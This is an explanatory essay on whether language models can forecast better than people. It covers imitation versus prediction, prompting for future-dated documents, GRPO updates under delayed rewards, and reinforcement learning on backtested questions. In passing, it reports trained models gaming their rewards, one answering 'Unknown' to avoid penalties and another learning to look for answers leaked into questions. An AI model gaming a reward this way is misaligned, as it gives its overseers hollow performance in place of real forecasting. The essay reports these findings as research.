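Besides people's answers, human text includes many records of events that the writers did not foresee. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky uses this to argue that training on human text need not limit a model to human intelligence. A journalist can report an event by watching it happen, and a scientist can write a results section by reading off the measurements. Predicting either text in advance can take more skill than writing it.

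His starkest example is a web page that lists the product of two prime numbers followed by the two primes. Anyone with a calculator can write such a page by choosing the primes first. A program that reads from left to right has to factor the product to predict the primes, which is far harder than multiplying them when they are large. Similarly, predicting exactly which error somebody will make could take a detailed understanding of that person, even though making the error takes no skill.

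A model trained to imitate text can forecast better than the people who wrote it, because some of the words it learns to predict report events rather than the writers' opinions. Suppose the training data contain many football previews, each followed by the result, and that the home side wins 62% of matches with a certain kind of preview. Even if every preview writer expected the home side to win 80% of those matches, the model would get its lowest average penalty by giving a home win a probability of 62%. Training on such text is training in forecasting with a proper scoring rule, and it can produce better forecasts than any in the data.

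A model gets no such practice from a 2026 article about coal in 2040. The article's next words depend on what its author thinks, so the model still gets its lowest penalty by matching authors' opinions.

It is unclear how much forecasting practice a model gets from ordinary text. News stories tend to give the outcome in the headline, so predicting the rest depends more on reading comprehension than on foresight. A model may also have already seen the outcome in another document and recall it instead of predicting it. Some researchers avoid this problem by training models only on old text. No document yet describes both the situation in 2026 and the outcome in 2040.

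In the discussion under Yudkowsky's essay, several readers objected that training a model on a demanding task doesn't mean it will learn to do it. A model that could factor large numbers would be better at predicting text about factoring, but nobody expects a language model to learn to factor numbers as large as those used in cryptography. Another reader disputed the essay's claim that predicting text is harder than being a human, arguing that human brains also predict what their senses will report, and that doing so perfectly would be just as unlimited a task. Yudkowsky replied that he was answering only the argument that a model trained to imitate text has no reason to become smarter than the people who wrote it. That narrower point seems right, and it removes one reason to expect a ceiling, but it doesn't show how far above human forecasters a real model would get.

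### Asking for a document from 2041

Even a model that could forecast better than people might not do so when asked. Yudkowsky compares a predictor to an actress who knows you well enough to guess your mistakes, and who makes them too when she plays you. By the same reasoning, a pure next-word predictor continuing a 2026 article about coal should write what a 2026 author would write.

One way round this might be to ask for a different document, such as a statistical report from 2041 that gives the coal figure for 2040. This is called conditioning: the prompt describes a situation, and the model produces the text it predicts would occur there. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) doubted that asking for a future document would work with the models of the time. Their best guess was that models mostly predicted a present-day text that fitted the prompt,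 because they had seen stories and forecasts that claimed to come from future dates but no real documents from those dates.

The effect is easy to calculate for the coal question. Suppose the model's own estimate would be 10%, while 30% of present-day authors say "yes". Let w be the probability the model gives to the document really coming from 2041. If a present-day author imagining 2041 would write "yes" as often as before, the model writes "yes" with probability

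w × 10% + (1 − w) × 30%.

If w is 5%, the result is 29%, nearly the same as when asking for a 2026 article. The imagined date brings out the model's own estimate only when w is close to 100%.

Hubinger and colleagues had only informal evidence for their guess, and they rightly held it weakly. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, tended to use "today" for the present even when prompted to write from a future date. A related model often labeled newspaper excerpts inauthentic when they were dated after 2022, but labeled the same excerpts authentic when they had earlier dates. However, it could reject an article dated 2050 and then accept it again when the date was changed to 2100. It also missed obvious clues, such as snow in New York in July.

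*ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories* (Pham and Cunningham, 2024) seemed at first to show that a model predicts better when asked for a scene set in the future. In mid-2023, Pham and Cunningham asked GPT-4, whose training text ended in September 2021, about events in 2022. Some prompts asked directly, while others asked for a scene in which somebody announced the outcome, and each prompt got 100 replies. The scenes named the right winner of the Oscar for best actor every time and the right best actress 42% of the time, but they missed best picture. Direct questions did much worse on the acting awards. GPT-4 refused to answer direct questions about inflation and unemployment, so part of the scenes' advantage was that they got an answer at all.

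The inflation results support the sceptics. One prompt had GPT-4 write a speech for Jerome Powell, then head of the US central bank, listing the past year's monthly inflation figures. The speech was set in October 2022, after the model's training data ended. GPT-4's figures were closer to what American consumers had expected in a survey at the time than to actual inflation.

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025), a later comparison, found little benefit from asking for forecasts as fiction. It used 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, which resolved after 38 days on average. Each model received the same news summaries with both prompts. One asked for a probability, and the other for a script, set on the resolution date, in which two famous forecasters discussed the question. OpenAI's o3 did worse with the script, with a median-forecast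 Brier score of 0.199 against 0.135 when asked directly. Most other models also did worse. Qwen3-235B did slightly better with the script, at 0.187 against 0.192, but the difference was well within the margin of error.

Lu's results don't settle whether the models simulated the future or the present. The script prompt described the two forecasters as never wrong, which may have pushed the models towards overconfident answers. The models had also had training beyond next-word prediction. Still, the results give no evidence that a future setting brings out hidden forecasting skill, though the questions were much shorter-range than the coal question.

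Better training might help a model predict text from future dates. Hubinger and colleagues suggest labelling every training document with its date and web address, so that a developer could ask for a page dated 2041 from a trusted site. They also suggest training on documents in date order, so that the model always predicts text newer than anything it has seen. But then the model either predicts only a short time ahead or gets very few examples of predicting further, and they doubt that practice at short-range prediction would straightforwardly carry over to long-range prediction.

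Even if the method worked perfectly, it would change only whose words the model predicts. The model's information would still end in 2026, and anything it wrote about 2041 would be its own forecast. A statistical report also presents a figure as a fact, so a single imagined report would show that coal had fallen below half or that it hadn't, without giving a probability. To recover a 10% forecast, one would have to generate a hundred reports and find that coal had fallen below half in about ten of them.

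Asking for the probability directly is simpler, provided the model reports its own estimate and not a typical author's. Developers can use rewards to train it to do that, and one reviewer of Yudkowsky's essay thought that by 2024 such additional training had already made the debate about pure text predictors of little practical importance. For the coal question, though, developers couldn't reward accuracy until 2041.

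## What reinforcement learning loses when the reward comes late

Reinforcement learning can train a model to surpass the people it learned from, because the score doesn't have to come from a person. But a training run needs a great many scores to arrive, round after round.

### One update, step by step

Most RL methods for language models are versions of the policy-gradient update. A widely used one, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which used it to train a model on mathematics problems. For each question x, the training program does four things:

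1. It has the model write a group of G answers, y₁ to y_G. (DeepSeekMath used 64.)
2. It gets a score Rᵢ for each answer from a checker.
3. It subtracts the group's average score, R̄, from each score. The result is the answer's advantage, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains as how much better an answer is than the average one.
4. It changes the model's internal numbers, θ, by

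Δθ = η × (1/G) × Σ (Rᵢ − R̄) ∇ log π(yᵢ|x).

Here π(yᵢ|x) is the probability the model gives to the answer, ∇ log π(yᵢ|x) is the change in θ that raises this probability fastest, and η is a small step size. The update makes answers that scored above average more likely and the others less likely. Subtracting the average score makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction.

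GRPO as first published also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that when answers are scored only as right or wrong and k of the G answers are right, the update points from the average wrong answer towards the average right one. Its strength is k(G − k)/G² without the division, and the square root of that with it. Both are zero when the answers are all right or all wrong, so the model learns nothing from such a group. Bay and Yearick calculate that this would happen to 44% of groups of eight for Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems.

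Steps 1, 3 and 4 take only computer time, but the update may have to wait at step 2 for the scores, and without them there is no average to subtract. A program can score a mathematics answer in a fraction of a second, but answers to the coal question can't be scored until 2041.

Even then, the update would contain little information. Suppose the model answers the coal question four times in 2026, with forecasts of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and the reward is the negative Brier score. The table shows each forecast's advantage under both outcomes, and its average advantage if the true chance is 10%.

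| Forecast | Coal stays above half | Coal falls below half | Average if the true chance is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.065 | −0.235 | +0.035 |
| 20% | +0.035 | −0.065 | +0.025 |
| 30% | −0.015 | +0.085 | −0.005 |
| 40% | −0.085 | +0.215 | −0.055 |

All four forecasts are scored against the same outcome, so the update always favours either the lowest or the highest. If coal stays above half, a forecast of 0% would have scored better than 10%. The averages in the last column appear only after many such questions. Asking for 400 forecasts instead of four wouldn't help, because they would all share one outcome. In mathematics, by contrast, each of eight attempts is right or wrong on its own, so a single problem gives a useful comparison.

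### Millions of games of Go

In the board game Go, the score comes within minutes. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which learned the game by playing against itself, starting from random moves. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how it learned. A neural network gives each possible move a probability and estimates who will win. Before each move, a search uses the network to explore continuations for about 0.4 seconds, and usually finds a stronger move than the network would choose alone. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner. The training program then adjusts the network to agree more closely with the search and to predict the winner better. The formula differs from GRPO's, but this update also needs the results of finished games.

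The first run played 4.9 million games in about three days. At 25,000 games per round, that is nearly 200 rounds, or about one every 22 minutes.

To compare this with imitation, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves of strong human players. It predicted 60.4% of the moves correctly, more than the self-taught network or any earlier published program. But the self-taught player beat it within the first 24 hours of training, as one would expect if imitation has a ceiling. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, however, because the self-taught network also learned from the moves its search found.

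If the referee took ten years to announce each winner, DeepMind could still play 4.9 million games in the first few days, but all of them would be between players who moved at random. The program would be corrected three times in thirty years, instead of nearly 200 times in three days. Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote in *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement, that for some problems human knowledge may be "too expensive, too unreliable or simply unavailable". For questions about coal in 2040, there is also no outcome yet to check answers against.

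### Few rounds of correction

Asking more questions in parallel gives a developer more results per round but doesn't make the rounds shorter. If a model answers 100,000 questions in 2026 that each take ten years to resolve, all the results arrive in 2036. The developer then corrects the model, asks new questions, and learns in 2046 whether the corrections worked. Asking a new batch every year would bring in results every year from 2036, but each correction would still take ten years to test.

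In some problems a few rounds of feedback are enough. Suppose a doctor has to choose between two drugs for each of T patients. The regret is the shortfall compared with always using the better drug. *Dynamic Batch Learning in High-Dimensional Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits* (2020) points out that medical trials have to proceed in phases, or batches, because a treatment takes time to show its effect. *Batched bandit problems* (2015) proves that a very small number of batches can keep the regret close to the lowest possible. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019) cites an earlier result that the number of batches needed grows only in proportion to log log T, which is less than 5 for a million patients.

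This works because both drugs are available from the start, so the first batch can test both. A government choosing between two known policies can do the same if it can try each in enough places. But a model can learn only from the answers it gives, and at first these may include no good ones. AlphaGo Zero learned Go in stages. After 3 hours it concentrated on capturing stones, like a human beginner. After 19 hours it had learned the basic ideas of territory and of which groups of stones can survive, and after 70 hours it was fighting several connected battles at once. The later skills probably depended on practice against opponents that already had the earlier ones, which no number of random games would have provided. Three rounds might be enough to find out which of today's forecasting methods works best over ten years, but are unlikely to produce a much better one.

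### Answers from a model that no longer exists

The update formula assumes that the model being trained wrote the answers. By the time results arrive in 2036 for answers written in 2026, developers will have replaced the model many times.

In principle, a developer can correct for this by weighting each old answer by the ratio of the probability the new model gives it to the probability the old model gave it. For long answers this ratio becomes unmanageable. If the new model gives each of 1,000 words a probability 1% higher, the ratio is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, and a few old answers can then dominate the update. GRPO uses a separate ratio for each word and limits how much each can count. That keeps the updates stable, but it only corrects for small differences between the models.

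Developers already deal with a mild version of this problem. To keep computers busy, many training systems let the model write new answers while updates are under way, so some answers come from a version a few updates old. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) describes the usual responses, which are to cap the lag, return regularly to fresh answers, or modify the formula to tolerate old ones.

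A small lag seems to do little harm. *DORA* (2026) reports that answers from the current model were right 58.9% of the time, compared with 55.6% for answers from a model one update behind. But the older answers were also longer, because harder problems take longer to answer and the model is updated more times before the answer is finished. Among problems of similar difficulty, the gap disappeared. This comparison measures the quality of the answers, not how much a model learns from them. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) finds that allowing a larger lag slows learning early in training.

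Larger lags do more damage. *GAC* (2026) tested a lag setting of 16 on an eight-billion-parameter model. Training on fresh answers scored 53.8%, and existing methods designed for old data scored four to five percentage points lower. The paper's own method, which changes how the program handles the updates, scored 53.7%. At a setting of 32, ordinary GRPO collapsed while the new method remained stable. Better methods can work with more lag, but these lags are at most a few dozen updates within a single training run. A ten-year lag would span several generations of models. Even AlphaGo Zero, which played a game whose rules never changed, trained only on its latest 500,000 games, or roughly the last seven hours of play.

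Developers can avoid this problem with pure forecasts. Once the coal figure is out, they can put the old question to the current model and score its new answer, provided the model hasn't been exposed to the outcome. This doesn't work for advice somebody acted on, because the result is evidence only about that advice, and the current model may recommend something else.

### Dividing one result among many decisions

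A single score at the end of a long answer doesn't show which parts were good. In DeepSeekMath's basic version of GRPO, every word of an answer gets the same advantage. Suppose a model writes an analysis of coal demand that overestimates how many plants China will close and underestimates the growth of solar power. If the two errors cancel and the final forecast scores well, the update makes both errors more likely.

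Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Comparing many answers to the same question reduces it, because if a mistake appears equally often in good and bad answers, training raises its probability about as much as it lowers it. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on AI agents and long tasks, describes more precise methods. Some give credit to segments of an attempt, and others look for connections across related attempts. These methods still require many attempts that differ in the right places, and each attempt needs its own result.

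In a simple model, the number of results needed to detect the effect of one decision grows in proportion to the number of decisions behind each result. Suppose a result is the sum of contributions from n independent decisions, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that a better choice in one of them would add 1. If half the results include that choice and half don't, it takes about 16n results in total for the difference between the two averages to reach twice its standard error. That is about 160 results for ten decisions and 1,600 for a hundred.

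When many decisions affect a result, it is hard to tell how much each one contributed, even if the result comes quickly. A long wait usually makes this harder because more happens between a decision and its result. A pension fund that follows a model's advice in 2026 will make many more decisions by 2036, as will governments and other investors, and the fund's value in 2036 will depend on all of them. A trustworthy measure of progress along the way, where one exists, would help separate their effects.

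### Lessons that have expired

A model trained in 2036 on forecasts it made in 2026 learns how the world changed in that decade. If solar power grew much faster than the model expected, training would raise its estimates of solar growth, perhaps just as growth slowed because grids couldn't absorb any more.

*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) analyses how delay affects a learner that makes one decision per round and sees the result some rounds later. It measures the effect on regret, which is the reward the learner loses compared with the best fixed strategy. If every round's conditions come from the same distribution, delay only adds to the regret, but if conditions can change arbitrarily, delay multiplies it.

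*Online Learning with Local Permutations and Delayed Feedback* (2017) gives the regret over T rounds with a delay of τ rounds as √T + τ in the steady case and √(τT) in the worst case, ignoring constant factors. For 10,000 rounds and a delay of 100, these formulas give 200 in the steady case and 1,000 in the worst case, compared with 100 with no delay.

One example of the worst case is a problem whose conditions change every τ + 1 rounds, where τ is the delay in rounds. The first result from each period arrives just as the period ends, so the learner has to make each decision using only results from earlier periods. The standard method for the worst case runs τ + 1 separate copies of the learner and gives each decision to a copy that isn't waiting for a result. With one decision a year for thirty years and a ten-year delay, there would be eleven copies, each making two or three decisions.

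The real world lies somewhere between these cases. A tonne of coal will produce as much heat in 2036 as it does now, but energy policy may change several times before then. Delay should therefore harm what a model learns about governments and prices more than what it learns about physical limits or the lifespan of power stations, though nobody can tell in advance exactly which lessons will last.

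### How many results it takes

Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.7, and compare a forecaster who reports 0.7 with one who reports 0.6. If the event happens, the first forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.16 − 0.09 = 0.07. If it doesn't, the first forecaster's score is worse by 0.49 − 0.36 = 0.13. The average advantage is

0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01.

The standard deviation of the difference is 0.2 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.092 per question, which is nine times the advantage. Over n independent questions, the standard error of the average is 0.092/√n. The advantage of 0.01 equals two standard errors when n is about 340.

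With ten questions, the forecaster who reports 0.6 scores better whenever six or fewer of the events happen, which is 35% of the time. Even with 340 questions, the better forecaster's measured advantage is less than two standard errors about half the time. Roughly twice as many questions would make the test reasonably dependable.

In general, if the true chance is q and the second forecaster is off by d, the number of questions needed is

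n = 16q(1 − q)/d².

Halving the error therefore quadruples the number of questions needed to detect it. Detecting an error of 0.05 when the true chance is 0.7 takes about 1,340 questions. But if the evidence supports 10% on questions like the coal one and most people say 30%, about 36 independent questions are enough.

An RL program adjusts the model slightly after every batch, without first testing whether the results are statistically significant, and relies on the errors cancelling over time. But noise in the results still affects each update, so when there are few results, the model changes mostly because of luck.

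Independence is the hardest condition to meet, because one recession or war can affect many of the questions at once. The earlier formula for the effective number of independent voters, N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ], also applies to questions. If the score differences have an average correlation of only 0.05, 340 questions count as 19 independent ones, and adding more from the same decade can never raise that above 20. Getting the equivalent of 340 independent questions would then take about 17 separate decades. A broad mix of questions might have a lower correlation, since a recession makes some events more likely and others less likely. But nobody can measure the correlation properly until the questions resolve.

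### Long tasks with quick checks

The length of a task is separate from the delay in checking it. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, rates models by the length of task they can complete half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about the most its tasks can measure reliably. Such a task may require hundreds of steps, but a program can typically check the result as soon as the agent finishes. Rapid progress on these tasks is therefore weak evidence about questions that take ten years to resolve.

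Researchers use "long-horizon" for both, so the two are easy to confuse. Chen and colleagues define a task's horizon as the number of decisions or actions needed to complete it. By that definition, the coal question can have a very short horizon because a model can answer it in one step, even though its forecast horizon is about fifteen years.

Long tasks have their own reward problem, and Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) offer a solution in *H1*. They join school mathematics problems into chains in which each problem uses the answer to the one before. In one example, a babysitter's earnings determine the price of a wallet, and the amount still needed for the wallet determines the length of a letter. The model gets a reward only if the last answer is right. Training begins with single problems and moves on to chains of two, three, four and five.

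Their simplified mathematical model shows why this helps. Suppose an untrained model gets each step of a chain right half the time. It will get every step of a ten-step chain right in only one attempt out of 1,024. In a group of eight, all eight attempts at the full chain will almost always score zero, so there is no update. Now suppose training first raises accuracy on each of the early steps to 93%. The model then gets the first nine steps all right about 52% of the time, and even if it still gets the tenth right only half the time, about 26% of attempts earn the reward. In the mathematical model, the number of attempts needed for a useful update grows exponentially with the number of steps if training uses only full chains, but only linearly with the gradual curriculum. This assumes that the trained model doesn't forget earlier steps as it learns later ones.

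Motwani and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model on chains of problems, with 200 updates at each chain length. Its accuracy on five-problem chains rose from 3.6% to 9.8%, while a model trained with the same amount of computing on five-problem chains alone reached 1.5%. The first model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition also rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, although its training used only chains of much easier problems.

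The curriculum reduces how many attempts a model needs, but it doesn't make any result arrive sooner. The researchers knew the final answer to every chain when they built it. For a ten-year forecast, the early stages might be forecasts for one month, one year and three years. Training at each stage would depend on that stage's results, and each round of training at the last stage would still require a ten-year wait. The curriculum would save time only if practice on the shorter forecasts made the ten-year stage almost unnecessary. A longer mathematics chain contains the shorter ones, but a ten-year forecast may depend on changes that hardly matter over a month.

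### Verifier's law

Wei proposes what he calls verifier's law, which states that the ease of training AI to do a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". He adds that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. He defines "verifiable" by five conditions, and slow questions fail some of them much more clearly than others.

| Wei's condition | Game of Go | Coal in 2040 | Surgery for one patient |
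|---|---|---|---|
| People agree what a good answer is | Yes | Yes, if the wording is precise | Arguably |
| Checking an answer takes seconds | Yes, once the game ends | Not before 2041 | No check exists |
| One can check many answers at once | Yes | Yes, from 2041 | No |
| The check closely tracks quality | Fairly well | Poorly for a single question | No |
| One can rank answers by quality | Over many games | Over many questions | No |

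The coal question fails most clearly on speed, but it also does badly on noise because a poor forecast can score better than a good one. Wei suggests averaging right-or-wrong results over many examples when a single result is too coarse to rank answers. This works for forecasts, but it takes hundreds of resolved questions, so speed is a problem again.

Wei's explanation for the law also helps explain why late rewards are a problem. He argues that a neural network learns most when it can take many training steps with plenty of signal in each. He calls speed of iteration critical, and thinks it is why progress has been much faster in the digital world than in the physical one.

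His evidence is weaker for slow questions than for fast ones. He points out that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But he says that benchmarks failing the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. Existing benchmarks therefore include few slow tasks, so we can't use them to tell how much harder such tasks are to train on. The law is best read as a claim about direct training, since a model could still get better at slow questions through skills it learned elsewhere.

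The law also treats the speed of checking an answer as a property of the task, but for a forecast it depends on the date. From 2041, a program will need only milliseconds to check an answer about coal in 2040. Developers will then be able to train on the question as quickly as on a mathematics problem, if they have a model whose training data doesn't include the answer.

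## Training forecasters on events that have already happened

A model's training text contains nothing about events after its knowledge cutoff, the date on which the text ends. Developers can therefore ask the model to forecast later events whose outcomes they already know, and score its forecasts at once. For example, a developer in late 2026 could ask a model whose text ends in December 2024 whether the world will burn more coal in 2025 than in 2024, then look up the figure. Researchers call this backtesting. They use it to test forecasting systems, and in the last few years they have also used it for training.

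Backtesting removes the delay that makes RL on forecasts slow. Developers can train the model on thousands of questions in a few days, correcting it after every batch. The method works only for forecasts that reach no further ahead than the time between the model's training cutoff and today, which is seldom more than a year or two.

### From a news article to a reward

Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, have too few questions for large-scale training. Most of the questions are yes-or-no, and each site's questions are concentrated on certain subjects, such as cryptocurrency prices on Polymarket and sport on Kalshi. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) instead used language models to write the questions, then trained a model called OpenForecaster on them.

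The questions came from 248,321 news articles published between June 2023 and April 2025. For each article, one model wrote up to three questions, each with background, a resolution date, the source that would settle it, and a short answer taken from the article. A sample question asks who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025, and the answer is Yulia Svyrydenko. Another model threw out about 60% of the questions, mostly because the article didn't clearly answer them, and kept the best remaining question from each article.

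Over 40% of the surviving questions contained the answer word for word, although the instructions had forbidden it. The checking model rewrote those passages, and a simple text search caught the remaining cases. The researchers also dropped questions with numerical answers and questions about events before 2024, which left 52,183 questions, or 7% of the original set.

When Chandak and colleagues trained a model on 30,000 questions without this cleaning, it became worse at forecasting, perhaps because it had learned to look for the answer in the question. Training on 30,000 questions without the hints improved its forecasting, and training on 10,000 fully filtered questions improved it more.

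The program adds up to five extracts from news articles to each question, since a human forecaster would read the news before answering. The articles come from frozen monthly snapshots of the news and date from at least a month before the question resolves. In tests on several models, such extracts raised accuracy by 9% to 18%. The model then writes several answers, the program scores each against the known outcome, and a GRPO update makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

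A question written from an article that reports the outcome can contain hints of that outcome. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) instead use a program that writes each question using only news published by a chosen date. A separate model with access to later sources then determines what happened. The first program can't reveal outcomes it hasn't seen, but later information still affects which questions are kept, because the researchers discard those that the later sources don't settle.

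### What the reward should pay for

For a question about the next prime minister, a model has to give a name and the probability that the name is right. Chandak and colleagues score the pair with a version of the Brier score in which higher is better. For a probability q, the score is 1 − (1 − q)² when the name is right and −q² when it is wrong.

Suppose the name has a true chance c of being right. The expected score is

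c[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − c)q² = 2cq − q²,

which is largest when q equals c. The score therefore rewards honest probabilities, and at the honest probability its expected value is c². On hard questions that is almost nothing. If the best available guess has a 10% chance, an honest model can expect 0.01, while a model that writes "Unknown" with a probability of zero gets exactly 0. Chandak and colleagues found that a model trained on this reward alone answered "Unknown" to about 40% of the questions. It had little reason to search for better guesses.

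Rewarding accuracy alone, with 1 for a right name and 0 for a wrong one, has the opposite fault, because the stated probability doesn't affect the reward and so training does nothing to make it accurate. The model trained this way got a negative average Brier-type score, worse than if it had given every answer a probability of zero.

Adding the two rewards solves most of the problem. The honest model's expected reward on the hard question rises from 0.01 to 0.11, so guessing is clearly worthwhile. Reporting q honestly still maximizes the expected reward, because q appears only in the Brier part. With this reward, the model wrote "Unknown" in about 4% of cases. It named the right answer more often than the model trained on the Brier part alone, and its probabilities scored equally well.

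OpenForecaster, which has eight billion parameters, got a better Brier score than OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, which is about fifteen times larger, on 302 later questions from news outlets that had supplied no training data. Several large models still named the right answer more often. The training also made OpenForecaster's forecasts for dates up to 2028 more consistent with one another and improved its calibration on tasks other than forecasting.

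### From picking good forecasts to training researchers

An early version of the idea used imitation learning instead of RL. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), Halawi, Zhang and colleagues had a model write many analyses of past questions, kept the ones whose forecasts had scored well, and trained the model to imitate them. To avoid rewarding extreme overconfidence, they compared each forecast with the market's. Under the rule as described in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025), if the market's forecast was 60% and the event happened, only forecasts between 60% and 75% counted as good.

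Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, used the outcomes directly as rewards. They took 10,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, picked a random date while each question was open, and gave a 14-billion-parameter model headlines from before that date. The reward was the negative Brier score, where the Brier score is the squared error of a forecast. In a larger run they added 100,000 machine-written questions. On 1,265 later questions, the model's average Brier score fell from 0.215 before training to 0.190 with seven forecasts combined. OpenAI's o1, a much larger model, scored 0.202, and market prices at the time of the forecasts scored 0.151.

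*Future-as-Label* came from the same company, Lightning Rod Labs, and tested its proprietary way of generating questions. It trained a 32-billion-parameter model on only 5,120 questions, using a logarithmic score. On 293 human-written questions from Metaculus, the model's Brier score improved by 27%. That gain is less impressive than it sounds, because the untrained model scored 0.247, hardly better than answering 50% to every question. Calibration error, the typical gap between the model's stated probabilities and how often the events happen, fell from 0.22 to 0.10. On the company's own generated questions, the Brier score improved by 19%.

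In these experiments, the developers choose what the model reads. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the model do its own research and rewarded the research too. Their training environment, *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), contains a dated news archive that the model can search only up to the day of the forecast. The model forecasts the same event on several dates. For example, it might forecast in September whether a country will close its last coal plant by Christmas, then again in October and November with more news to read. Once the outcome is known, the program scores all of these forecasts against it.

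This turned 1,028 events into 3,965 training tasks. On 230 events from March to May 2026, the model's Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626. These scores look much worse than the others because Ye and colleagues use the many-outcome version of the Brier score, in which spreading probability evenly over K options gives 1 − 1/K. An even spread scored 0.771 on their test questions.

A version trained on one date per event reached 0.668. The gap was widest, at 0.072, for forecasts made more than two weeks before the event, and only 0.017 for those made in the last three days. This suggests that training on both early and late dates for the same event improves early forecasts. But the single-date version was also trained on a quarter as many different situations, so some of the benefit may come from variety. The extra dates also don't add any outcomes, so if an election result surprises everyone,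 the model's forecasts will be wrong on all four dates.

Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a smaller model to search the live web, using 2,113 Polymarket questions. They chose only questions on which the market was still uncertain, with prices between 10% and 90%. On 265 test questions, the trained model scored 0.254 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256, where lower is better. They present this as beating the frontier, but the difference is far too small to mean much on 265 questions, and both models did slightly worse than if they had answered 50% every time. The market scored 0.189. Training brought clearer gains on other measures. The model's calibration error fell by 31%, it answered nearly all of the questions, up from 79%, and it made fewer searches.

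The scores use different scales, so the table shows what fraction of the penalty for an uninformed guess each model avoided before and after training. An uninformed guess gives every option the same probability.

| Work and test questions | Uninformed guess | Before training | After training | Penalty avoided, before | Penalty avoided, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues (2025), Polymarket | 0.250 | 0.215 | 0.190 | 14% | 24% |
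| Turtel and colleagues (2026), Metaculus | 0.250 | 0.247 | 0.179 | 1% | 28% |
| Turtel and colleagues (2026), generated | 0.250 | 0.243 | 0.198 | 3% | 21% |
| Ye and colleagues, Forecast-Dojo | 0.771 | 0.731 | 0.626 | 5% | 19% |
| Ye and colleagues, FutureX | 0.680 | 0.612 | 0.528 | 10% | 22% |

The gain is fairly consistent across the rows, but they use different questions, so they can't be used to rank the methods. By the same measure, Polymarket's prices avoided 40% of the penalty on the first row's questions.

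Some of the gain probably comes from learning that most things people ask about don't happen. In one Metaculus tournament, only 18.8% of a common type of question resolved yes. On such a set, a forecaster who always predicts 18.8% gets a Brier score of 0.153. A model that used to predict 50% too often can therefore improve a lot by learning to give lower probabilities.

To help separate the skills, Ye and colleagues saved the articles that the trained and untrained models had found and gave them to several models. Every model forecast better with the trained model's articles, but only by 0.011 to 0.016. When both read the same articles, the trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06. It still led by 0.035 with no articles, which suggests that over half of the 0.06 advantage came from better default probabilities and the rest from better use of what it read.

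If training mainly corrects how a model states its probabilities, a method that takes less computing power might be enough. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), mentions a separate program that adjusts a model's forecasts afterwards and that outperformed training the model itself. They recommend comparing the two approaches with equal data and computing power. But such a program can't find better articles or suggest a more likely candidate for next prime minister, whereas OpenForecaster and Ye and colleagues' model both got better at picking the right answer after training.

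### How dividing by the standard deviation changes the forecast

The original GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. On a mathematics problem, this only makes the update stronger or weaker, but on forecasts it changes what the model learns, because the spread of the scores depends on how the event turned out.

In the earlier coal example, the four forecasts were 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and the true chance was 10%. Their scores have a standard deviation of 0.057 if coal stays above half and 0.168 if it falls below half. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore cuts the weight of the rare outcome, which should teach the model not to forecast too low, by a factor of about three relative to the common one.

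Ye and colleagues prove what this does when the groups are large. The model learns as if each outcome k had, instead of its true probability qₖ, the probability

(qₖ/σₖ) / Σ(qⱼ/σⱼ),

where σₖ is the standard deviation of the model's scores if k happens, and the sum runs over all outcomes. (The full formula adds a small constant to each σ to avoid dividing by zero.) For the coal forecasts this gives

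(0.1/0.168) / (0.1/0.168 + 0.9/0.057) ≈ 3.6%.

Training now pulls the model towards 3.6% when the right answer is 10%.

The pull also gets worse as the model's forecasts move. If they lie close together around p, the standard deviation is roughly proportional to 1 − p for a "yes" and to p for a "no". The model then learns towards the true odds multiplied by its own current odds. If the true odds are 1/9 and the model forecasts 25%, or odds of 1/3, it learns towards odds of 1/27, which is 3.6% again. Once it reaches 3.6%, it learns towards 1/9 × 1/27 = 1/243, or 0.4%. Forecasts for anything less likely than not would move towards zero, and the rest towards 100%, unless something else in the training stopped them.

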